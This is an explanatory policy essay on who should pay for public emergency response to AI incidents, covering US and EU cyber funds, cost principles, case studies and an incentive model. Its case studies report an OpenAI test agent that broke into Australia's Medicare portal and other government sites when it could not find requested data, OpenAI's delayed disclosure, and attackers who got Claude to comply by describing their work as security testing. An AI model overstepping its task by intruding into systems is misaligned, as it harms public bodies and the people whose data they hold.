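# Who should pay for public emergency response to AI incidents

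## Public response to an AI incident and the bill it leaves

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems sometimes break into government networks, set off false alarms or help knock out services that people depend on. Public bodies then take reports, send specialists, look after the people affected and repair what they run. Taxpayers pay for this work unless a law, a contract or a court order moves the cost to someone else. The main candidates are the developer (the company that trained the AI model), the deployer (the company or agency that put the model to use in a product or service), the AI industry as a whole, and insurers.

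Governments have had to decide who pays for mountain rescue, toxic waste cleanup and oil spill response, and they have reached different answers. AI adds its own difficulty because several companies may be involved in one system, and the damage may exceed the value of everything they own.

### What counts as an AI incident

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system causes harm or a serious threat of it. It can involve a system that misbehaves, such as the OpenAI agent that breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026, or a working system that criminals use to attack someone.

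Writers on incident reporting disagree about which events should count. Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes that developers write a "national security case" before release, a structured argument that the system poses no unacceptable danger. Any event that weakens a claim in that case would count as an incident, even if nobody came to harm. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, also want near misses recorded, but would make reporting compulsory only for narrowly defined, severe events. By contrast, the US Congress's cyber reporting law excludes events that endanger a computer system without compromising it.

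A definition of an AI incident used to decide who pays should include threats, because sending police and engineers to a false alarm can cost as much as sending them to a real incident.

### The response, step by step

Emergency response begins when someone reports an incident to the authorities, a duty that is new for AI developers. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) sets out the deadlines. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, gives large developers 24 hours to report an incident that carries an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, gives them 72 hours. Companies that follow the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models have two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to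 report a serious cybersecurity breach.

Hospitals and utilities, the likelier victims, would report under separate rules. In the United States, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is supposed to write these under a 2022 law. It was still collecting comments in February 2026, months after the rules were due, according to *CISA Seeks Additional Feedback on Cybersecurity Reporting Rules* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. Whoever files a report pays for writing it, while the public pays for staff to read it, including at night and at weekends if a 24-hour deadline is to be useful.

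The next step is triage, in which an agency decides how serious the event is and whom to send. CISA does this in the United States. In the EU, national cyber crisis authorities do it, and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ranks their requests for outside help. China's standards committee for the field, TC260, has sorted AI incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. Triage costs little beyond salaries, but it requires staff who understand AI models, and governments have few of them. The US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had $10 million for all of 2024, as Gailmard and colleagues note.

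Containment means stopping the damage from spreading. The organisation under attack does much of this itself, with help from CISA, a national response team or private contractors, and the money goes on malware analysis, searches for intruders and new network defences. The crudest method is to shut systems down, as the European Commission did with certain services after an AI-assisted attack (Arghire, *European Commission Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattack Disrupted Services*, 2026). A shutdown costs responders little, but people lose the service until it is restored. When an AI agent is involved, responders may also have to stop it at its source, which only the model's host can do. Ortega would therefore put a government agency in charge of emergency containment and require developers to notify it within 24 hours.

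Investigation overlaps with containment and can continue long after it. Police try to identify who is responsible, while technical agencies work out what went wrong. Ortega would give the lead agency power to test the developer's system extensively from outside and, to a degree, to examine its inner workings. Investigation matters more for deciding who pays than its cost suggests, because a government cannot bill anyone until it knows who caused the incident.

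State and local emergency managers, health departments and police have to protect the public while systems are down. They redirect ambulances if a hospital's systems fail, and issue warnings and provide safe water if a water plant fails. They spend money on overtime, transport and supplies to do this.

Restoration, the last step, often requires the most expensive equipment purchases. Public hospitals, utilities and agencies hire technicians to rebuild their systems and replace hardware and software.

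### Three kinds of cost

Response costs are what public bodies spend because of a particular incident to contain it, investigate it, protect people and restore services. Readiness costs are what a government spends on keeping staff and equipment for emergencies, whether or not one happens. Victims' losses, such as a private clinic's lost income or a patient's injury, belong to neither category.

An argument about who should pay one of these three costs does not carry over to the others. Response costs result from a particular event, so the party that caused the event is an obvious candidate to repay them. Readiness costs have no such single cause, so if the first developer to have an accident had to cover ten years of analysts' salaries, its bill would depend on bad luck. The general taxpayer or the industry whose products make the analysts necessary is a better candidate. Victims can seek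 compensation through the courts and from their own insurers. Their losses affect the public bill mainly because victims and governments may end up claiming the same company's assets.

Response costs are harder to separate from readiness costs in practice than by definition. A CISA analyst who spends a month on one incident would have drawn the same salary anyway. The response bill is therefore small if a government counts only its extra spending, and larger, perhaps several times larger, if it counts a share of salaries and equipment. Any scheme for recovering the money has to choose between these methods. A public hospital's costs are also hard to classify, because its repairs are a response cost but its lost income is a victim's loss.

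Readiness costs more than response in ordinary years. The White House's April budget request (2026) puts CISA's main operating account at the equivalent of 3,291 full-time staff in fiscal 2025, falling to 2,528 in 2027. AFCEA, a defence and security communications association, puts the agency's total proposed budget for 2027 at $2.49 billion, a net cut of more than $385 million. Much of that money is not for emergencies, and nobody can say with confidence what share of the rest is due to AI. The White House request also includes $319.5 million for emergency management grants, which help fund the state and local offices that would hand out water in an emergency.

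### Taxpayers pay first: the US and EU cyber funds

Agencies pay for their response from existing budgets, and the cost stays there unless someone has the legal power and the will to shift it. The United States and the EU have also set money aside for severe cyber incidents. Neither fund is specifically for AI, but an AI agent shutting down a water utility would be the kind of event they are meant to cover.

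Congress created the US Cyber Response and Recovery Fund in the infrastructure act of November 2021. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' report on the bill behind the Fund, *Cyber Response and Recovery Act* (2022), cites attacks on energy infrastructure, food-processing plants and transit systems. Until then, CISA had advised the victims of such attacks, and the committee thought the agency needed more powers and more money.

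Under the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, the Secretary of Homeland Security must formally declare a "significant incident" before CISA can spend the Fund's money on a response. To do so, the Secretary must find that such an incident has happened or is about to, and that the resources available elsewhere are probably not enough. A significant incident is one likely to do demonstrable harm to national security, foreign relations, the economy, public confidence, civil liberties, or public health and safety. The Secretary cannot delegate the decision, and a declaration lapses after 120 days unless the Secretary renews it. CISA may then spend the money on technical help for public and private bodies, and on grants for new hardware, software and contract staff. Even without a declaration, the Secretary may use the Fund to line up standby contractors.

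CISA may give this help "on a reimbursable or non-reimbursable basis", but any reimbursement would come from the party that received the help. A hospital might therefore have to pay while the developer whose agent struck it paid nothing. The U.S. Code provisions on the Fund give CISA no claim against whoever caused the incident for cost recovery (repayment by a private party of what a public body has spent on a response), although the Secretary must tell Congress who the perpetrator is, if known. Congress also allowed the Fund only two sources of money, its own appropriations and repayments from other federal agencies. The bill that the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs approved also allowed any other income from the Fund's activities, but the enacted law does not, so money that a company paid back would not refill the Fund.

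Congress authorised $20 million a year from 2022 to 2028, and the money has accumulated. OpenOMB's *Cybersecurity Response and Recovery Fund* (2025), part of a public collection of federal spending approvals, lists $19.95 million of the 2024 instalment as unspent on 1 October 2025. The OpenOMB entries for 2022 and 2023 give the same figure. The White House reports no spending in fiscal 2025 and a balance of $80 million at the end of it. Another $20 million for 2026 brought the available total to $100 million. The administration expected to commit $20 million of that during the year and asked for no new money for 2027. The Secretary's powers under the scheme expire in November 2028. The fund has been more of a reserve than a working source of money, and any money CISA spent on cyber emergencies in 2025 therefore came from its ordinary budget.

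The EU Cybersecurity Reserve holds services rather than cash, unlike the American fund. The Cyber Solidarity Act, in force since February 2025, provides for contracts with private security firms that agree in advance to send responders. The EU budget supplies €36 million through the Digital Europe Programme, under an agreement that the European Commission's *ENISA to operate the EU Cybersecurity Reserve* (2025) announced in August 2025. According to ENISA (2025), the Reserve runs from 2025 to 2027, and the EU can extend it. The funding averages €12 million a year for 27 member states, the EU's own institutions and some neighbouring countries.

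A national cyber crisis authority or response team can request help with a significant or large-scale incident without a ministerial declaration. It must first take all appropriate measures of its own, and it must receive an answer within 48 hours. If several requests compete, the assessors consider factors such as the severity of each incident, the kind of organisation affected and the risk of spread across borders. The help covers responding to the incident and initiating recovery, which leaves most of the rebuilding to the victim or its government.

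If nobody needs the responders, the EU can convert their contracted time into exercises, training and other preparation. ENISA's *EU Cybersecurity Reserve* explains that the purpose is to use EU money effectively. The arrangement is sensible, but it means the same euro can pay for readiness or response, depending on whether anyone needs the responders that year. An official who wanted to bill a developer for its share would first have to work out which of the two the money had paid for.

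The chapter of the Act that governs the Reserve contains no clause for recovering the cost from whoever caused an incident. ENISA told the news service Agence Europe that it could not disclose the Reserve's users or services, so an outsider could not work out what such a claim would be worth. Pisonero Hernández reported for Agence Europe in May 2026 that the Reserve was active for all member states and that Moldova was the only country outside the EU to have benefited from it. Ukraine gained access the following month, according to the European Commission's *EU provides cyber support to Ukraine against major attacks* (2026).

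Both schemes deal with attacks on computer systems and pay mainly for technicians, so if a chatbot helped someone make a pathogen, or an AI-generated hoax emptied a city's schools, health and police budgets would have to cover the cost.

### What AI emergency plans say about money

China has gone furthest in including AI in general emergency planning. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as dangers to monitor and prevent. In September 2025, TC260 issued emergency guidelines for generative AI services, based on the four phases of China's Emergency Response Law: prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. According to Zhang and colleagues, the guidelines say that AI service providers should invest in preparedness, monitor continuously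 for problems, respond quickly and review their own performance afterwards. Providers therefore pay for their own readiness, but the duties described do not include repaying a fire service or a public hospital.

Western documents divide the work in much the same way. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed the federal government to promote incident-response capacity in the public and private sectors. It also recommended a centre through which operators of critical infrastructure could share information about AI-related threats, as Gailmard and colleagues recount. The California, New York and EU rules described above require companies to report and to publish or maintain safety frameworks. Ortega's proposal describes the government's role in more detail than any of these. Under it, developers report an incident, an agency contains and investigates it, and the developers then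 make and pay for the improvements the agency orders. The proposal has no step at which developers repay the agency.

There may be a reason to keep bills out of reporting rules. The EU Code includes the principle that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, and sending a company an invoice each time it reports one would fit poorly with that. But when the rules don't assign the cost of the response, the public pays it in practice.

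### Four alternatives and two principles

A government that wants someone other than the taxpayer to pay has four main ways to go about it:

- It can charge for the service, by sending a bill, usually at a set rate, to whoever needed the response or set it off.
- It can respond with its own money and then use cost recovery to make the responsible developer or deployer repay it.
- It can impose a levy, a compulsory charge that AI companies pay into a fund before any incident occurs.
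- It can require AI companies to carry insurance that covers response costs up to some limit.

The usual argument for shifting the cost away from taxpayers is the principle from environmental policy that the polluter pays, meaning that whoever causes a harm should pay to prevent it and clean it up. Part of the appeal is fairness, since a company that earns money from a risky product should not leave others to pay for the damage. The other part is economic, because if taxpayers cover the emergencies, an AI service sells for less than it costs society and its maker has less reason to spend on safety.

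The principle works best when the harm has a single source, such as one factory's waste pipe. An AI incident can involve a developer who trained the model, a deployer who connected it to a hospital's systems, a criminal who gave it instructions and a hospital that had put off its security updates. Each is a cause in some sense, and the one most to blame may have no money.

The main rival view is that emergency help is a public good that the state owes to everyone. Economists call something a public good when one person's benefit takes nothing from anyone else's and nobody can be shut out of it. Much incident response fits this definition. When CISA stops an AI agent from spreading beyond one utility's network, it also protects other utilities, whether or not they would have paid. The view also has a moral basis, which is that people in danger have a claim to help because they are in danger,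 whatever caused it. EU lawmakers wrote some of this idea into the Cyber Solidarity Act, under which the European Union acts "in a spirit of solidarity".

The public-good view makes a strong case for public provision of emergency response, but a weaker one for leaving taxpayers with the final bill. A government can help everyone immediately and settle who pays later, as it might when it puts out a fire and then sues the arsonist. The two principles conflict over who ultimately pays. The public-good view is more persuasive on readiness, because standing capacity protects everyone and no single company is the reason it exists. For the response costs of an incident with a known cause, polluter pays is more persuasive, provided that the polluter can pay.

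### A hypothetical case

Suppose an AI agent disrupts hospitals and water utilities. Public bodies spend $300 million on the response, and other losses come to $2 billion. The developer has $1 billion of assets that creditors can reach, and the deployer has $500 million. All claims rank equally, so every creditor receives the same fraction of what it is owed.

The $100 million available in the special US fund in 2026 would cover a third of the response, and the EU Reserve's three-year budget would cover considerably less.

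Suing works better but still leaves taxpayers with part of the bill. If both companies were fully liable, their $1,500 million in reachable assets would cover about 65 cents on the dollar of the $2,300 million in claims. The government would recover roughly $196 million, leaving taxpayers with $104 million. If only the developer were liable, the rate would drop to about 43 cents and the government would recover $130 million. In either case the companies are judgment-proof, meaning they have too few reachable assets to pay what they owe, so further liability no longer deters them.

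The government's share also reduces what the victims receive. If the government claimed nothing, the hospitals, utilities, patients and others with losses of their own would divide the whole $1,500 million. When it claims its $300 million on equal terms, $196 million goes back to the taxpayer and the victims receive the remaining $1,304 million.

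## Who has paid so far in cyber incidents, false alarms and outages

Public bodies have mostly paid for their own response to AI incidents so far, and few have published what they spent. The best-documented case, from Australia, is also one of the simplest, because a single company trained and ran the model, admitted what had happened and could afford to pay.

### The breach of the Medicare statistics portal

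Services Australia, which runs Australia's Medicare health insurance scheme, publishes Medicare statistics through an online portal. In June 2026 OpenAI asked an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, to find out how much the government spends per person on skin medicines in the state of Victoria. OpenAI used the agent's model only for internal testing, without the safety measures of its public products. When the agent could not find the figures, it broke in to look for them, as Stanciuc reports in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (2026).

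Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline of what happened next, based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It turned to the Medicare portal between about four and five in the morning on 19 June, Australian time, and found that the server would carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page without an account or password. It read parts of the internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and wrote a small test file to the server.

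Stanciuc reports that it also took login credentials, but OpenAI told Services Australia in September that it had found no evidence of access to credentials or patient records. The difference affects the cost of the response, because an agency that suspects someone has its passwords must replace them and check whether anyone has used them.

The breach went unnoticed in Australia for almost three months. OpenAI found it only in August, while reviewing old training runs. It had begun that review after its agents broke into the AI model and dataset host Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's security team had a record of the Medicare breach by 12 August but did not tell Services Australia for another 29 days. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, but conceded that it should have given notice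 much sooner, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

OpenAI finally sent an email at 2.42am on 10 September, to a Services Australia address for security tips from the public. Staff found it about 36 hours later, during a daily sweep of the inbox. After the weekend they began checking whether the flaw was real and started repairs at the same time. Analysts at the agency's round-the-clock security centre worked on it overnight, and penetration testers, who attack systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses, helped confirm the flaw on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about the breach until nine days after the email.

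The response then expanded from one agency's security team to several parts of government. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach in late September. The government set up a taskforce to investigate and began moving sensitive Medicare data to new platforms (The Queenslander, *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force*, 2026). The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) led a rapid review with the National Cyber Security Coordinator, the AI Safety Institute, Services Australia and the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency.

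More intrusions came to light during the same weeks. Stanciuc reports that a model found working login details in a public crime map at the New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research and used them to obtain logs and settings. At the Victorian Department of Health, agents used an exposed access key to download survey totals. The data they took from the Institute of Health and Welfare appears to have been public already. OpenAI told these bodies on three dates between 10 and 24 September, so their separate investigations began at different times. By early October, the company had confirmed that its agents had accessed data in at least five federal and state government websites.

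### What Australia spent

The Australian government does not appear to have published the cost of its response or asked OpenAI to repay any of it. PM&C's *Terms of Reference* for the rapid review required officials to examine whether existing offences, liabilities and penalties were enough to deter such incidents, but did not include recovering public money. The executive summary of PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* criticises the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure but gives no cost for the work that followed.

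Most of that cost was probably staff time. If, for illustration, fifty officials each spent six working weeks on the incident, at A$1,000 a day for salary and overheads, their time would cost A$1.5 million. Counting only overtime and outside contractors might give a small fraction of that.

Even with a full set of timesheets, Australia would have to decide which of its work OpenAI ought to pay for. The case is stronger for some items than for others:

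| Work | Reason to bill OpenAI | Reason not to |
|---|---|---|
| Confirming the breach and checking for further damage | The agent's intrusion made the work necessary | Few, apart from the problem of counting salaries |
| Repairing the flaw in the portal | The breach turned a routine repair into an urgent one | The flaw existed before the agent found it |
| Moving Medicare data to new platforms | The breach prompted the move | The new platforms protect the data from every later attacker |
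| Running the taskforce and the rapid review | OpenAI's late notice was one of the problems that officials had to examine | Much of the review concerns future laws and other companies |

A fair bill would include the investigation and perhaps the extra cost of making repairs in a hurry. It would exclude most of the money for new platforms, because the developer would otherwise be paying for a better system than the government had before the breach. OpenAI could also argue that the agencies shared the blame. Kwon described the Medicare breach as "not super-sophisticated", and anyone could have found the keys and credentials in Victoria and New South Wales. He sensibly told the inquiry that Australian organisations should invest more in protecting their websites, but for the public bodies that had just paid to clean up after OpenAI's agents, this would mean further spending.

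Australia had reasons to avoid a dispute over money. The rapid review describes OpenAI's behaviour since the disclosure as constructive. It also calls close cooperation with industry the foundation of the country's approach to cybersecurity, and recommends encouraging leading AI companies to set up research and safety work in Australia. Officials may not think a bill of a few million dollars is worth a dispute with a company whose records they need to investigate a breach and whose investment they hope to attract.

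The government planned penalties instead. In November it accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and announced a new AI safety regulator, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The regulator would be able to punish companies that break mandatory safety rules, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report incidents quickly. The review also suggested making it a crime for developers to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a model's harmful conduct.

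A penalty is a poor substitute for cost recovery. Its size usually depends on how badly the company behaved, so it could be far more or far less than the agencies spent. The money also normally goes to the treasury, and Services Australia would receive none of it unless the government chose to pass it on. A developer that followed every rule could still cause an expensive incident and owe no penalty.

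### OpenAI's review and its offer of credits

OpenAI has spent far more on its own investigation than Australia is likely to have spent on the response. In early October, it reported that its models were reviewing past agent activity by searching about 50 petabytes of records, using around 7,000 dedicated chips. It put the cost at more than US$500,000 (A$717,000) a day. At that rate, the A$1.5 million in the illustration above would pay for about two days of the review, and a month would cost more than the EU Cybersecurity Reserve receives in an average year.

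The daily figure works out to about $3 per chip per hour, close to what cloud companies have charged to rent a high-end AI chip, so computing could account for almost all of it. If OpenAI moved chips from other work, the figure reflects what those chips were worth elsewhere more than new spending. As with government salaries, it is then unclear whether to count resources the company would have paid for anyway.

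The review is the clearest example in these incidents of a developer paying for part of the work its own agents made necessary. It has produced evidence that no government could have gathered alone. OpenAI also benefits, since it has to understand its models' behaviour to sell them safely. But its spending on the review does not reimburse the agencies for their share of the investigation.

The review has created more work for others. By early October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents involving its agents. The company errs on the side of giving notice even when it is unclear whether the information was meant to be public (The News International, *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe*, 2026). That is the right policy, because only the organisation concerned can judge what the information is worth to an attacker. But each notice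 obliges somebody to search logs, test a website and perhaps call in a contractor. If each organisation's costs are modest, few will think it worthwhile to bill OpenAI, even if the total is large.

When OpenAI apologised in late September, it promised Australia a taskforce of local experts who do not work for the company. Before the end of the year, the taskforce was to propose better reporting rules and ways to secure government systems. OpenAI also offered Australian governments and businesses credits from Daybreak for Frontline Defenders, a $1 billion fund that subsidises the protection of essential services. Until then, most of the fund's help had gone to the United States.

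Credits could count as repayment if they saved an agency money it would otherwise have spent. Suppose an agency spent $1 million responding to a breach, and the developer then gave it credits with a list price of $1 million. If the agency had already planned to buy $200,000 of the developer's services, the credits free that much of its budget. It may find the other $800,000 of services useful, but they don't cover the overtime and contractors it has already paid for. If supplying the services costs the developer $400,000, the developer has paid less than half the list price, and it may gain a paying customer when the credits run out.

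OpenAI's offer falls further short of repayment than this example. The credits are open to businesses and governments in general, including those with no response costs to recover, and their amount does not appear to depend on what any agency spent. They also pay for future protection, which is a readiness cost, rather than for the response that has already happened. They are better understood as a contribution to defence than as repayment, though they may still do a great deal of good, particularly if they help agencies find flaws before the next AI agent does.

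Hugging Face asked for $100 million of computing power after its own breach. That amount would pay for 200 days of OpenAI's review at the rate OpenAI reported. The request concerns a private company's losses, so it isn't a public cost, but it is a useful comparison. Hugging Face hosts AI models and has to buy a lot of computing power, so a grant of it would be nearly as useful as cash. A statistics office in Sydney would have much less use for it. A government that accepted payment in kind would do better to set the amount in money first and let each agency choose what to take.

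### The PHP emergency patches

In October 2026, several Australian government websites went offline while staff made urgent repairs, though this time no AI agent had broken in. Security researchers had used OpenAI and Google models to find flaws in PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use. After they reported the problems, PHP's maintainers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws on 21 October, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (October 2026).

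Word of the flaws leaked early, and many website operators feared that attackers with AI tools would strike before they could install the fixes. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and other organisations temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026). By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass attacks, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (October 2026).

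Each website's operator paid for its own repairs, and no one seems to have added up what public bodies spent. Each operator's technicians had to find every server running the affected software, install the new version, check that the site still worked and look for signs of an intrusion. For a large government, that can mean thousands of hours of work in a few days.

Sending this bill to OpenAI or Google would be a mistake, even though their models are known and both companies could pay. The flaws were already in PHP, and a criminal could have found them first. Researchers who report such flaws save the public money in the long run, and charging for each discovery would discourage companies from letting their models look for them. PHP's maintainers shouldn't be billed either, because they give the language away and have little money.

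The emergency still had an AI-related cost. If AI finds serious flaws faster than people used to, public bodies have to patch more often and at shorter notice, and they need more technicians on call. This extra spending can't be traced to any single discovery, so it belongs with readiness costs.

### False alarms

A false alarm can cost public money even if no AI system has accessed a public computer. On the night of 3 December 2025, a small earthquake shook Lancashire, in north-west England. A picture then spread on social media that seemed to show severe damage to Carlisle Bridge, a railway bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail, the public body that owns Britain's main railway tracks, stopped trains over the bridge at about half past midnight, inspected it and found it sound. The stoppage delayed 32 passenger and freight services, and trains were running normally again by about two in the morning.

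Network Rail complained that the hoax had cost taxpayers money but gave no figure. The direct cost was probably small, consisting of an inspection and some controllers' time, while the delays cost passengers and freight companies more. Nobody publicly identified the person who made the picture or the tool they used, and the use of AI was strongly suspected but not confirmed.

Network Rail could hardly have ignored the picture, because a real collapse would have endangered anyone on the next train and an inspection cost little by comparison. The same reasoning applies to most public bodies that receive an alarming image, so better fakes will lead to more inspections even if officials grow more sceptical. A railway with sensors or cameras on its bridges could check a report in minutes, but the public would again pay to buy and maintain them.

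In the autumn of 2025, teenagers in the United States and Britain used AI image generators to make fake pictures of a homeless stranger in their home and sent them to their parents, some of whom called the police. Officers have to treat such a call as a real burglary until they know otherwise, so they drive to the house at speed and may enter with weapons drawn. Each call costs a police force little money, but it takes officers away from other work and puts people at risk.

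These pranks are much easier to trace than the Lancaster picture, since the parent usually knows who sent the image. But the sender is a teenager, and it is hard to see why the developer should pay for what the teenager did. Many tools can produce such a picture, and someone with patience could have made one in photo-editing software years ago. A developer might bear some responsibility if it had advertised the prank or ignored repeated warnings. Otherwise the claim against the sender is much stronger, although the sender may have no money.

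In another Australian case, the government did get some money back for false information. Deloitte, a consulting firm, had charged the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations A$439,000 for a report on welfare compliance. According to the AI Incident Database, academics found invented references and a misattributed legal quotation in it. Deloitte acknowledged limited use of generative AI, issued a corrected version and gave a partial refund. The refund was for a defective product, not for the cost of an emergency response. Still, the department was in a far better position than Network Rail, because it had a contract with a known company that, as the deployer, answered for its own report. The department did not need to find out which model had produced the errors.

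### Robotaxis in a blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation in San Francisco cut power to about 130,000 customers. Traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Driverless taxis run by Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, stopped at junctions and blocked traffic. Waymo suspended its service that evening.

Waymo had designed the cars to treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross, but in some situations a car would send a request to a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go. With so many lights out at once, requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and cars waited in the road. The cars crossed thousands of dark junctions that day without trouble, but some stopped while police and firefighters were already busy with the blackout.

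The city's emergency staff therefore had to spend time on stranded cars. There appears to be no published total of the cost. The main loss was probably delay to other work, which does not show up in any budget. A police officer earns the same wages for an hour spent getting a car out of a junction as for an hour directing traffic, but meanwhile another junction has no officer.

Waymo is easy to identify as the company involved, because its name is on the cars and it both developed the driving system and operated the taxis. Separating its share of the cost from that of the blackout is difficult, because Waymo did not cause the fire and human drivers also struggled without traffic lights. A fair charge would cover only the extra work that the stalled cars created, such as the time officers spent moving them or trying to reach the company. The city could measure that work if dispatchers logged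 each such call separately. Reconstructing it months later from general records would be much harder.

A city could reasonably expect robotaxi companies to plan for blackouts, because power cuts are a familiar hazard and a whole fleet can fail at once, unlike individual drivers. The argument for charging Waymo is therefore stronger than the one for charging the developers whose models found the PHP flaws. It would be stronger still if cars stalled the same way in a second blackout.

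### Tracing a cost to a model

To bill a developer, a government has to show that an AI system was involved, identify the model, connect the developer to what the model did, and work out how much extra the response cost as a result. The Medicare breach comes closest to meeting these conditions. OpenAI trained the model, gave it the task and ran it on its own systems. No customer had altered the model, and no criminal had given it instructions.

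Even so, Australia depended on OpenAI for most of the evidence. Kwon agreed at the inquiry that the breach might have gone undiscovered without the company's email. Agents from Anthropic, another AI developer, have also broken into other organisations' websites. Anthropic told the same inquiry that it had searched for unauthorised access to Australian government systems and found none. The government has no obvious way to repeat either company's search, because the records belong to the developers. Mandatory reporting, which both companies said they would welcome, would require them to disclose what they find, but regulators would still need some power to check that they had searched properly.

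Deciding who should pay is harder in cases of misuse, because a criminal or foreign government uses the developer's product to cause the damage. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model in attacks on about thirty organisations, including government agencies. The attackers had got the model to comply by describing the work as legitimate security testing. Anthropic could connect the activity to its product because the attackers used accounts on its service. It closed the accounts and notified victims.

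The company's records showed that Claude was involved, but not how much of the cost Anthropic should bear. The attackers were clearly to blame but could not be made to pay. A victim might argue that the safeguards should have caught them sooner. Anthropic could reply that it had detected the campaign, and that the attackers would otherwise have used another model or done more of the work by hand. To set a fair share, a government would need to know how much worse the model made the attack, which cannot be determined from logs.

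Much of the evidence that helped in these cases is missing when the incident involves an open-weight model. The developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone can download it and run it on their own computers. The developer then has no record of who uses the model or for what. An attacker can retrain it to remove its safeguards, and may start from a version that someone else has already modified.

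If investigators seized a computer with a copy of the model on it, they would know which model the attacker had. They would still have to show that the model made a difference to the attack, and that the original developer was responsible for behaviour that others may have changed. If they have only the malicious code left on a victim's network, they may be unable to tell whether AI wrote it. Any scheme that relies on tracing therefore gives developers of open-weight models an unintended advantage, whether or not their models do more harm.

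An investigation into an anonymous fake can fail at an earlier stage. Some image generators attach hidden marks or records of origin to their pictures, but others do not, and people can remove the records by taking a screenshot. Software for detecting AI images misses some of them and wrongly flags some real photographs. A railway that has stopped its trains at midnight also has little reason to spend several thousand pounds on forensic work to recover the cost of one inspection.

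A government that relied entirely on billing the responsible developer would therefore collect mainly from companies that run their own models, keep good records and disclose what they find. The public would still pay for the response to most attacks with open-weight models and almost all anonymous hoaxes.

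## How the payment rule changes behaviour

Who pays for an emergency also affects how many emergencies there are. A developer that expects to be billed has more reason to test its models and restrict what its agents can reach, but less reason to call for help when something goes wrong. An agency that can pass on its costs has less reason to keep them down. Economists worked out most of these effects for accidents and pollution, and their analysis fits AI incidents fairly well.

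### The standard model

Suppose a developer spends an amount x on care, meaning testing, monitoring and anything else that makes an incident less likely. The chance of an incident is p(x), which falls as x rises. If an incident happens, public bodies spend r on the response, and losses of h(r) remain after they have done their work. Society's expected cost is

x + p(x)[h(r) + r]

and the best outcome is the one that makes this total as small as possible.

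Once an incident has happened, only the part in brackets can still change. Public bodies should therefore keep spending as long as another dollar of response prevents at least a dollar of harm. The figures below are invented for the hypothetical case in which an AI agent disrupts hospitals and water utilities.

| Response spending ($ million) | Losses that remain ($ million) | Total ($ million) |
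|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,500 | 3,500 |
| 100 | 2,700 | 2,800 |
| 200 | 2,200 | 2,400 |
| 300 | 2,000 | 2,300 |
| 400 | 1,950 | 2,350 |

Raising spending from $200 million to $300 million is worthwhile because it prevents $200 million of losses. Raising it again to $400 million prevents only another $50 million of losses, so the second increase costs more than it saves.

The developer should keep spending on care as long as each extra dollar lowers the expected cost of incidents by at least a dollar. It should therefore stop where −p′(x)[h(r) + r] = 1, where p′(x) is the change in the chance of an incident per extra dollar of care, h(r) is the harm and r is the cost of the response. If taxpayers cover the response, the developer counts only h(r) and stops where −p′(x)h(r) = 1. Each dollar of care saves it less money, so it spends less on care and incidents happen too often. This is moral hazard,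 which means taking less care because someone else will bear the loss.

*Optimal Cleanup and Liability after Environmentally Harmful Discharges* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1992) proposes making a polluting firm responsible for cleanup and strictly liable for the remaining harm, meaning that it must pay for that harm whether or not it was careless. The firm then faces the full cost to society, so its cheapest option is also the cheapest for everyone. It pays for the cleanup and the remaining harm, but not for the harm that the cleanup prevented. In the table, that means $2,300 million rather than $3,800 million.

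### A $22 million safety measure

Suppose the hypothetical incident has a 2% chance of happening in a given year, and the developer can cut this to 1% with a safety measure that costs $22 million. The measure lowers society's expected cost by 1% of $2,300 million, or $23 million, so the developer ought to buy it. Whether it does depends on what it stands to lose:

| Developer's position | Most it can lose ($ million) | Saving from the measure ($ million) | Buys it? |
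|---|---|---|---|
| Owes everything and can pay | 2,300 | 23 | Yes |
| Can pay, but the response is free | 2,000 | 20 | No |
| Owes everything, but has $1,000 million of assets | 1,000 | 10 | No |
| Has $1,000 million of assets, and the response is free | 1,000 | 10 | No |

Charging for the response decides the matter when the developer can pay, and changes nothing when it cannot.

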